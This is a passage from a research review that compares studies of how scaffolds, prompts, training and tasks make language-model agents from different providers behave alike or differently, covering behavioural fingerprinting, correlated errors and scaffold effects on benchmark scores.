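Parikh suggests that JSON and XML narrow the answers because providers train models to call tools in those formats. If so, the finding would be especially relevant to scaffolds, but Parikh could not test this explanation without access to the training. Using software to force the output to fit a fixed schema narrowed the answers only slightly more. Among the 36 models that support this, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain text, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.53 when the software also enforced the schema.

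Answering in JSON sometimes made models' answers less alike. When naming a fruit in plain text, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 each chose mango in all 20 attempts. In JSON, Terra chose apple every time, while Fable chose mango in 19 of 20 attempts. When naming a color, Fable never chose cerulean in plain text but always did in JSON.

The study used a single wording for each format, so some of the effect may come from the wording. Its prompts also had no wrong answers. Parikh notes that less variety does no harm in tasks with one correct answer, such as copying a date from a document. For agents, the finding applies most directly to choices with several acceptable options, such as which tool to try first.

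### How far one system prompt carries across providers

In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out to help companies detect stolen system prompts. They tested one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on eight benchmarks. For each benchmark, they wrote an original system prompt, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated prompt that set a different task in the same field. Each model answered 250 questions three times under each prompt. They then scored how alike the replies were using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

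Within a benchmark, the choice among the three prompts explained on average 24.4% of the variance in these similarity scores. This average leaves out a benchmark of legal contracts, because a loading error paired its prompts with the wrong questions. The share ranged from 42.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, to 1.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the prompt can change the reply. On GSM8K, a model writes out its reasoning, and its style varies with the prompt. Many MMLU questions have one standard answer, and the replies look much the same under any prompt. The scores compare the text of the replies, so two GSM8K replies can score as very different and still reach the same answer. The 42.9% therefore mostly reflects how models present a solution, and the prompt may have had a smaller effect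 on whether they got it right.

The 24.4% figure probably overstates the difference between two scaffolds' prompts for the same job, because one of the three prompts set a different task. Changing the task changes replies more than changing the working instructions would.

Chen and colleagues recorded one model's replies under a system prompt, then ran a paraphrase of that prompt on a model from another provider. They tested whether similarity to the recorded replies could distinguish replies under the paraphrase from replies under an unrelated prompt. The average AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, was 0.876 when the model stayed the same and 0.725 when it changed. A prompt therefore has a similar effect on models from different providers, though the similarity is weaker than within a single model. Every condition used a system prompt, so the experiment can't show whether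 sharing one made the models more alike than they would have been with no system prompt.

Transfer failed on some very short replies. When the task was to label a sentence's sentiment, comparing Claude's recorded replies with GPT's gave an AUC of 0.239, so GPT's replies under the unrelated prompt usually looked closer to Claude's than its replies under the paraphrase did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Claude's unusual way of formatting short answers, a difference that a required schema would have removed. In a test with only Claude, they added one sentence asking for a formal academic tone before the paraphrased prompt. On a task with short replies, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547, so a single instruction about style hid almost all trace of the rest of the prompt. On MMLU, the same sentence made almost no difference.

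### Whether models are alike before any scaffold acts

A shared prompt has less to narrow if models already give much the same answers without a scaffold. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that they do. They put 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users to 25 models and collected 50 answers per model to each question. The average similarity between two models' answers, again measured with embeddings, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in a product description of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not bring real diversity if their training overlaps.

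Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) dispute how much these numbers prove. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity of answers to different questions, which is only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher, because they share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lowest average similarity between models that Jiang and colleagues reported.

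Some of the effect survived this stricter test. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Those were pairs of answers from one model, however, so they measure repetition within a model more than similarity between models. The re-evaluation also confirmed that a single idea dominates in the paper's best-known example. Of 2,150 answers by 43 models to a request for a metaphor about time, 90% compared time to a river. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have used that comparison since antiquity, and that without human answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether models are unusually uniform.

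In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers from each of 23 open-weight models to 390 prompts in 13 languages, and compared them with about three existing human answers per prompt.

| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.657 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| The same model twice | 0.857 |

Answers from different models are more alike than answers from different people. Answers from reruns of a single model, the baseline in the last row, are even more alike, so switching models adds variety that resampling does not. The gap between models and people may be partly due to length, because the models' answers were about four times as long. Davey and colleagues found that length didn't explain the gap between a resampled model and people, but they didn't repeat that check for pairs of different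 models.

Embeddings mostly capture what an answer means. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scores similarity in meaning separately from similarity in wording and formatting. A score is high when answers from two models are almost as similar as two answers from the same model. Meaning scored 0.905, overlap in wording 0.341, and the use of bold or other emphasis 0.364. Models therefore differ most in wording and formatting, which a system prompt or required format most easily standardizes. Putting models in one scaffold may make them look much more alike, although their ideas were already similar.

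A format can also bring out a preference that models already have. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors used the topics they later tested. The model then favored one comparison for four of the five test topics. Adding one training example that compared time to a sandwich did not teach the model to make that comparison, and 48% of its metaphors for time still used a river. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the preferences come from the original training on text and that the format only brings them out. They tested one small model on metaphors, so the result may not extend to other tasks.

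### Prompts that spread answers out

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could make answers more varied. They asked 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings. One rewording asked for originality, and another told the model to avoid the answer that most language models would give. The most effective rewording told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The table shows effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings vary.

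| Prompt | Within one model | Between models' average answers | All answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 17.4 | 6.5 | 43.7 |
| Poet persona | 28.9 | 8.1 | 120.2 |

The prompt made each model's own answers much more varied but separated the models only a little. By a second measure, the average distance between answers, the prompt did not separate the models. This distance rose for the pooled answers under all five rewordings, but the distance between the models' average answers fell under four of them. Under the plain request, the average distance was 0.341 for all answers together and 0.191 within a model. The difference of 0.150 means that differences between models account for about 44% of the variety, and repeated sampling of one model accounts for the rest.

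Some of the added variety may be only new wording. Another model, Claude Fable 5, sorted a sample of the answers by their main idea. Among the answers it could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to 34% with the poet persona. The estimated number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

A shared system prompt can therefore narrow or widen the range of answers, depending on its content. A prompt that specifies a procedure probably narrows it, while a request for unusual answers widens it, mostly by making each model's own answers more varied. Prompts can also widen the gap between models' scores, as worked examples did on τ-bench.

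### From single answers to long runs

All of these experiments ended after one reply. An agent may produce dozens of replies, and a fixed format constrains each of them less than it constrains a one-word answer. When a scaffold requires a shell command in JSON, the command can be a long script that two models write quite differently. Parikh did not test tool calls, and Chen and colleagues did not test agents.

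Small changes in how often models agree at each step could also add up over a run. If two models chose the same next action with a probability of 0.95 at every step, they would take the same path through 40 steps 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). If a shared format raised the probability to 0.97, they would do so 30% of the time. These figures assume that steps are independent, which they are not in real runs. Two agents that take different paths may run into the same failing test and return to the same fix, or an early difference may lead them to work on different files for the rest of the run. The influence of the system prompt may also weaken as command output fills the context window, or persist because the scaffold sends the prompt again with every call.

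Embedding scores also don't distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct answers. Models from different providers sometimes give identical wrong answers, and two agents can describe a bug in nearly the same words but submit different fixes, only one of which works.

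## Likeness and difference that come from the model and the task

A scaffold supplies the prompt, the tools and the answer format, and the model decides the rest. If each model makes those decisions in its own consistent way, an observer who sees only an agent's actions should be able to identify the model. Several research teams tested this in 2026, mostly for security reasons. A website owner may want to know which model is browsing the site, and a customer may want to check that a service runs the model it advertises. Their experiments also show how much of a model's own behavior remains when different models share a scaffold.

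### Recognizing a model by its actions

In behavioral fingerprinting, researchers run each model on many tasks in the same scaffold, record every action and convert each run into a list of numbers, such as the average time between clicks or the share of steps spent running tests. They train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to match these numbers to models, then count how often it names the right model on new runs. With 14 models, guessing would be right about 7% of the time. A score well above that means the models differ consistently, while a score near 7% means either that they act alike or that the researchers recorded the wrong things.

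In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as browser agents on four sets of questions and shopping tasks, using the live Wikipedia and Amazon sites. All the models ran in Midscene.js, a scaffold that shows the model only screenshots. A program in each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and their timing, and a classifier used these records to identify the model. The researchers scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of a model's runs that it finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. F1 for individual models ranged from 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets, to 96%, for Seed-2.0-Lite on one of the Wikipedia sets. On each set, F1 was above 70% for most models.

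Timing gave the strongest clues to which model was running, especially how much the gaps between actions varied. These gaps may partly reflect how fast a provider's servers respond rather than the model's decisions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions, the original classifier did much worse, but one trained on delayed runs recovered most of the lost accuracy by relying more on click positions and the mix of keys pressed. The models' choices therefore identified them even when the timing was unreliable.

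The researchers repeated the test in a second scaffold, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's HTML text as well as screenshots. Classifiers could identify the models there too, but a classifier trained in one scaffold did little better than guessing in the other. Training on runs from both scaffolds brought the average F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. So each model has a recognizable style in each scaffold, but that style changes with the scaffold, which means model and scaffold interact in behavior too.

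Coding agents are also recognizable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, built LIDAR, a method that gives an agent six small programming tasks in three pairs. The tasks in a pair have the same goal but differ in one condition. One pair tests whether the agent checks its work after an edit, another how it reacts to a temporary failure, and the third what it does when the written specification conflicts with the tests. LIDAR compares the six runs with earlier runs by known models in the same scaffold.

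LIDAR identified the right model among 24 from eight families 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the scaffold (OpenCode, OpenHands or mini-SWE-agent), compared with 4% for guessing. When the test included models for which LIDAR had no earlier runs, it distinguished known models from unknown ones with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The tasks were designed to bring out differences, so these figures are weak evidence of how differently the models would handle ordinary work.

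Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tried to identify both the model and the scaffold behind AI-driven cyberattacks. They set up decoy services that demand something revealing, such as a written record of a change, before handing over credentials. Their method uses the model name that the agent declares, if it looks valid, and otherwise compares the agent's writing style with samples from known models. It picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, but that figure depends partly on declared names and so doesn't measure writing style alone. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the declarations became unreliable, but the writing still gave useful evidence. The researchers also tested the writing-style classifiers on scaffolds or kinds of tasks left out of training, so writing style may carry over between scaffolds better than clicks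 and timing do.

The same team recognized scaffolds by whether they mask passwords in tool output, how long they let a command run and whether they run several tool calls at once. These checks identified the right one of four scaffolds in 92% of runs. Comparing this accuracy with the one for models doesn't show which are easier to recognize, because guessing would be right 7% of the time for models and 25% for scaffolds.

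### Close scores, different habits

A classifier can show that models differ without showing how. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes the differences in more detail, using runs in a simple scaffold called Simple Strands Agent. In its main experiment, 21 models each attempted 1,320 tasks five times, for a total of 138,600 runs. Later additions bring the total to about 154,000.

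Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same pass rate on SWE-bench Verified and similar ones on SWE-bench Pro, but they tested their work differently. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus wrote its own small tests early, made most of its edits in the middle of a run and spent most of its last steps on the project's existing tests. Gemini relied on its own small tests almost throughout and ran the existing ones only at the end.

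The researchers also measured the code's distance from a correct fix at each step, defined as the share of the closest verified fix that the code still lacks. If a fix has six pieces and the agent has written two, the distance is 4/6, or 0.67. An agent backtracks when the distance rises above its lowest value so far, for example because the agent undoes a correct edit. Averaged over runs, backtracking peaked at 0.047 for Gemini and 0.014 for Opus. Both values are small because both models usually wrote the whole fix in one edit (77% of runs for Gemini and 70% for Opus).

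On Deep-SWE, a benchmark of larger repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also had equal pass rates, and neither backtracked much. However, the typical GPT run had covered half the distance to a fix after 41% of its steps, compared with 69% for the typical Grok run.

Some of these differences may come from the scaffold, which treats model families slightly differently. It gives Claude models a target number of tool calls, such as 50 or more, but tells Gemini and Grok only to use tools as much as possible. GPT models get their own editing format, and Grok sees files without line numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the tool calls by kind, including those from its own runs.

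Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, include a rerun baseline, which most such comparisons lack. They analyzed 143,209 runs on SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from recent changes to public software projects. Among these, they found 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold with different models and had pass rates within one percentage point of each other. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share of steps spent exploring and the number of test runs. For the baseline, they split the repeated runs of a single agent into two halves and compared the halves in the same way.

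| Number of measures showing a clear difference | Two halves of one agent's runs | Two different models |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least 2 of 6 | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 0.8% | 96.7% |

Chance alone often produces one difference but very rarely three, so rerun noise can't explain the differences between models. The table doesn't give the size of those differences, and the paired models may come from the same provider.

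Badertdinov and Golubev also tested whether agents could be recognized by their behavior. They described each of 107 agents, all run in one SWE-agent-like scaffold, with eight numbers, such as how often the agent switched between kinds of action and whether it finished without a passing test. They left out pass rates, run lengths and tool names. Using an agent's numbers from half of the software projects, they picked out the same agent in the other half 85.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. The agents had not all attempted the same mix of tasks, which may have made the matching easier.

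The study's comparison of successive model versions shows that models can become more alike while the scaffold stays the same. All the figures below come from the same 110 tasks, run in the SWE-agent-like scaffold.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 47.2 | 33.2 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 12.8 |
| File reads that request a range of lines through the shell | 7% | 61% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
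| Test runs with shortened output | 23% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Edits made by a Python script | 0.3% | 4% | 8% | 55% | 72% |

Newer Claude models read files in short ranges and shortened their test output, as GPT-5.4 already did. The scaffold alone doesn't explain these shared habits, because Opus 4.6 used the same scaffold and mostly lacked them. The models still edited files in very different ways. The number of actions also depends on the reasoning effort the user selects. GPT-5.5 took 24 actions at medium effort and 43 at extra-high effort, about as many as Opus 4.7 took at high effort.

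*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds, across 345,667 public runs from 21 benchmarks, stable patterns attributable to the model after accounting for the task and the scaffold.

### Recognizable models can still fail together

The team with three providers can't tell from any of this whether its models make independent mistakes. Suppose model X always finishes by running the project's tests and model Y never does. A classifier could tell them apart in every run, yet both models could fail exactly the same 20 tasks out of 100 because the instructions for those tasks leave out a requirement.

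A classifier can tell agents apart by a tiny difference if it is consistent. When Badertdinov and Golubev reduced each agent's description to four numbers about its mix of actions, two halves of the same agent's data had an average similarity of 0.971, where 1 means the same proportions. The most similar other agent scored 0.966, yet this small gap identified the right agent 63% of the time. Their case studies also include pairs of agents that used very different methods on tasks that both solved in all five attempts. Different methods can presumably also lead to the same failure, so researchers have to measure shared failures directly.

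### Tasks with one natural route

Models may also act alike because a task leaves them few alternatives. An agent has to find a booking before cancelling it, whichever model it uses. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) measured how common such constraints are on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and technical tasks using applications such as Google Calendar and Notion. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times.

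Lee defines a task's canonical path as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, in any order. To measure how strongly a task leads agents to the same tools, Lee computed the Jaccard overlap between the tools used in each pair of successful runs. Among the 74 tasks with at least three successful runs, 58% had an average overlap above 0.6, which Lee describes as a strong canonical path. That is about 43 of the 108 tasks in the full set. Strong paths were no more common among easy tasks than among hard ones.

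To check that one family's habits weren't producing the paths, Lee recalculated each path without the family whose run was being examined. Lee then looked at the 488 cases in which the same model sometimes solved a task and sometimes failed it. The successful runs overlapped more with the path than the failed ones did, by 0.06 on average. The gap was undetectable in the first half of the runs and clear only by the last quarter. A tool call outside the path raised the chance that the next call would also be outside it by 23 percentage points. Failed runs thus tend to leave the path late, and successful runs resemble one another more, so a study that compares only successful runs will make models look more alike than they are overall.

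Lee attributes the paths that successful runs share to the tasks, because agents need certain information before they can take certain actions. But every model in the data had the same instructions and tools. Leaving out one family of models rules out that family's habits as the cause, but not the tools. If Toolathlon had offered several interchangeable ways to read a calendar, successful runs might have overlapped less.

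A scaffold could also keep agents closer to a path by restarting runs that stray from it. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest, three quarters of the way through, would raise the success rate of those runs by 8.8 percentage points. These restarts would make agents more reliable and also more alike, because they would steer every model back to the same tools.

### Habits learned in training

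Models from different providers can also share habits because they learned from similar material. One model may have learned from another's output, a practice called distillation. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of distillation in customer-service tasks from τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. They ran 18 model versions from 8 providers and compared each with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

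The study's main difficulty was separating shared habits from steps that the task requires. To cancel a flight, every model has to call the cancellation tool, so a shared call to it reveals nothing. Some models also look up the reservation first to double-check it. Yang and colleagues therefore sort the tools separately for each task:

1. They collect the tools that each successful model used.
2. A tool that all the successful models used counts as mandatory, and they set it aside.
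3. A tool that only some of them used counts as optional.
4. For two models, they calculate the share of optional tools on which both made the same choice, either to use the tool or to skip it.

If a task has four optional tools, and two models both use one, both skip two and differ on the last, they agree on 75%. The measure excludes mandatory tools. Including them would have raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with Claude from 67% to 83%, and the agreement of models from other providers by 12 points on average.

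Yang and colleagues average this figure with two others to get a score called Action Graph Similarity. One of the two compares recurring patterns in the order of actions, such as checking a record after changing it or retrying a failed call. The other compares how models pass the result of one tool call to later ones.

| Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Optional tools | Order of actions | Reuse of results | Average |
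|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi-K2, thinking mode | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Kimi-K2, without thinking | 70.2% | 73.3% | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% |

Kimi-K2, from Moonshot, resembles Claude Sonnet 4.5 about as closely as another Claude model does, and more closely on two of the three parts. Yang and colleagues suggest that it inherited habits from Claude, citing a comparison in which Kimi-K2 in thinking mode was 5.8 points closer to Claude than to GPT-5. But all eight models in that comparison were closer to Claude than to GPT-5, and the gap for DeepSeek-R1 was larger, at 7.7 points, so GPT-5 may be the unusual one. Kimi-K2's resemblance to Claude also depends on its mode, since its agreement on optional tools falls by 12 points without thinking.

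The study also reports that models from the same provider are 5.9 points more similar than models from different providers, but this figure comes from only three pairs. Two Claude models scored 87.2%, two DeepSeek models scored 86.7%, and a DeepSeek model paired with a Claude model scored 81.1%. Changing Kimi-K2's sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved its similarity to Claude by up to 5.3 points, nearly as much. The 5.9-point difference is therefore weak evidence about providers in general.

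The distillation experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 200 τ-bench runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, then measured its similarity to Claude and, as a control, to DeepSeek-R1, which had played no part in the training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
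| Similarity to DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Qwen's behavior moved toward Claude's and away from DeepSeek-R1's, so it didn't just become a better agent overall. But its similarity to both models rose by about the same amount (0.23 and 0.20) on a standard measure that compares whole sequences of tool calls, including mandatory ones. Most of the shift toward Claude came from how Qwen reused results; its agreement with Claude on optional tools rose only from 0.55 to 0.60. The experiment shows that a few hundred examples can transfer some habits from one provider's model to another's, but not that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 this way.

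### The same wrong answers without a scaffold

The strongest evidence that models from different providers share mistakes comes from multiple-choice tests run without an agent scaffold. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

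| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

The expected rates differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. Almost every pair of models exceeded the expected rate. That rate assumes that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of real questions, so some of the agreement may come from the questions.

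Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement on wrong answers rose by about 14 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face. A team that picks the best model from each of three providers may therefore be picking models whose remaining errors are unusually alike.

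The study also shows how this can weaken a review. When one model graded the others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own provider. Multiple-choice questions are far simpler than long coding tasks, though, and an agent can often find a mistake by running its code. So the overlap in agents' failures may be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

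### Telling the scaffold's influence from the other causes

Two models run in the same scaffold can behave alike because of the task, their training or the scaffold itself. To isolate the scaffold's effect, researchers have to run the same models on the same tasks in at least two scaffolds, several times each. The task and the training stay fixed, so if the models are more alike in one scaffold than in the other, the scaffold is responsible. Researchers still need the rerun baseline, as some invented figures for optional-tool agreement show.

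| X and Y in scaffold A | X and Y in scaffold B | X and its own rerun, A | X and its own rerun, B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | B brings the models closer together |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | The task, the training or something both scaffolds share |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | B makes each model more consistent, and X and Y differ no more than reruns do in either scaffold |

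In the second case, researchers would need further comparisons to separate the effects of the task from those of training. They could compare pairs of models from one provider with pairs from different providers, and add tasks that can be solved in several ways.

Yang and colleagues ran a small version of this test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 14 τ-bench tasks. One scaffold was a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The other was OpenHands, which adds instructions, such as to combine several actions and use efficient tools.

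| Similarity of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain loop | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Order of actions | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Reuse of results | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The average of the three rises by 23 points, about four times the difference the study found between same-provider and cross-provider pairs. This is direct evidence that a scaffold can make models from two providers behave more alike. Because of this result, the researchers used the plain loop for their main experiments, so that a scaffold's instructions wouldn't hide the effects of training. But the test covers only 14 tasks and has no rerun baseline in OpenHands. The same two models agreed on 71% of optional tools in the study's main results, so the starting value of 0.21 is unusually low and the rise may be smaller on other tasks.

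Badertdinov and Golubev also ran two models in two scaffolds each, but each model's second scaffold was its own provider's.

| Model and scaffold | Edits made with the scaffold's editing tool | Edits made by a Python script |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, SWE-agent-like scaffold | 37% | 5% |
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 92% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, SWE-agent-like scaffold | 0.5% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31% | 55% |

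Opus 4.7 changed its editing method almost completely in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 kept using Python scripts for more than half of its edits in Codex. The two models shared only one scaffold, so these figures can't show whether sharing it brought them closer. In Hu and colleagues' step counts, which come from two shared scaffolds, OpenCode brought one pair of models closer together and moved another pair further apart.

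Running the models in two scaffolds can still miss an influence common to both. Many coding scaffolds use the same core loop, and if two of them shorten test output in the same way, the effect of that shortening on the models would look like an effect of the task or the training. Comparing a minimal scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent with one that has many more tools and instructions reduces this risk.

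## How much the scaffold moves benchmark scores

Researchers have reported that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by less than one percentage point in one case and by 34 points in another. Some of the conflicting results come from closely related benchmarks. The results differ mostly because researchers chose different scaffolds and tasks, ran each agent a different number of times, and expressed the results in different ways.

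### Studies that found large effects

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2026) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. They wrote a "generalist" scaffold with the same prompts and tools for every benchmark and compared it with scaffolds built for a single benchmark. The specialized scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a subset of SWE-bench Verified. If the two scaffolds were equally good, one or the other would win at least 11 of 12 comparisons about 0.6% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because some comparisons use the same model at different reasoning settings and so aren't fully independent.

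Zhang and colleagues list the size of such gaps for several models.

| Benchmark | Model | Higher-scoring scaffold | Lower-scoring scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent, 68% | Generalist, 34% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 Medium | SWE-agent, 46% | Generalist, 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | xAI's own, 72–75% | SWE-agent, 58.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code, 55.4% | SEAL, 45.9% |

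Zhang and colleagues credit the first two rows to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The paper by Kapoor and colleagues doesn't list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its models, so the row for that model presumably comes from a later version of the online leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues collected these cases to support their argument that scaffolds often matter more than models, so the table probably shows the upper end of the range.

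*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that changing the scaffold on τ-bench moved one model's score by up to 0.267 and reordered the models. With 15 tasks, 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. Even if all four changes favored the same scaffold, a standard test for paired results would give p = 0.125, so the swing could be chance. Worked examples tripled the gap between two Claude models on τ-bench, but Kapoor and colleagues discovered that the worked examples in the benchmark's official code included real tasks from the benchmark, and they dropped that scaffold from their analysis. If the comparison of four scaffolds used the same examples, the gap may be partly due to one model making better use of leaked answers.

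### Studies that found small effects

*What Does a Harness Buy?* ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated the runs with nothing changed. The researchers counted the tasks that flipped, meaning one run solved the task and the other did not. The table shows the median number of flips between pairs of runs on the 45 hardest tasks.

| Difference between the two runs | Tasks that flipped |
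|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 13% |
| Scaffold | 13% |
| Model | 26% |

Averaged over the seven models, the scaffolds also scored about the same. Claude Code was 0.4 points above mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 above OpenCode on these tasks, and both differences could be chance. The researchers ran four of the models on the easier tasks, 445 of which could count toward the score, and could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons. To check whether each scaffold was reliably better on particular tasks, they compared two rounds of runs with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, only one of a pair of scaffolds solved the task in each round. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7, which is about what chance would produce.

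Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Across mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% to 96.6% of the 642 tasks, and Kimi K3 solved 96.0% to 97.7%. The third model, Inkling, solved 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored close to the maximum, so the scaffold had little room to raise their scores.

In both studies, the scaffold affected cost more than scores. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode and succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36 for OpenCode.

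### Why a large gap can be a small share of variance

Dan and colleagues attributed only 0.3% of the variation in single pass-or-fail outcomes to the scaffold, but this measure makes the scaffold's effect look smaller than a table of pass rates would. If a model solves 68% of tasks in one scaffold and 34% in another, as in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 row above, the average is 51% and the variance of a single outcome is 0.51 × 0.49 ≈ 0.250. Each scaffold lies 0.17 from the average, so the scaffold contributes 0.17² ≈ 0.029, or only about 12% of the total, even though a 34-point gap would transform a leaderboard. Inkling's 7.5-point gap between Pi and OpenCode works out to 1.3%.

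The 0.3% also averages over models that respond differently to the scaffold. It measures only the effect shared by GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, so a large loss for Inkling alone is mostly averaged out or counted in the interaction.

The difference in units doesn't explain everything, because the gaps in pass rates also range from under 1 point to more than 30.

### Weak scaffolds, bad fits and time limits

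The largest gaps often involve a scaffold that wasn't built for the task, such as the generalist scaffold, or one that the researchers connected to it badly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A comparison that used the minimal adapter would have measured the quality of the adapter rather than the scaffold.

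A scaffold's instructions can also contradict the benchmark's. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, requires a blank reply when the agent can't find an answer, but the scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used asked for an answer along with a field set to "false". Models sometimes explained why they had no answer instead of leaving the reply blank, and they lost points for it. Every model in that scaffold received the same contradictory instructions, so the conflict may make different models fail in the same way, as well as lower their scores.

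Limits on time and output can have larger effects. *Finding the Right Fit*, which ran five models in four shared scaffolds on three benchmarks, traced several failures to them:

- Pi's shell has no default time limit. In 34 runs, the last command never returned, and the agent waited until the task's time ran out.
- OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request without its required content. Only one of the 55 scored above zero.
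- When a model's reply hits the output limit, Pi ends the run. openJiuwen asks the model to continue, which rescued 100 runs, and 48 of those went on to score above zero.

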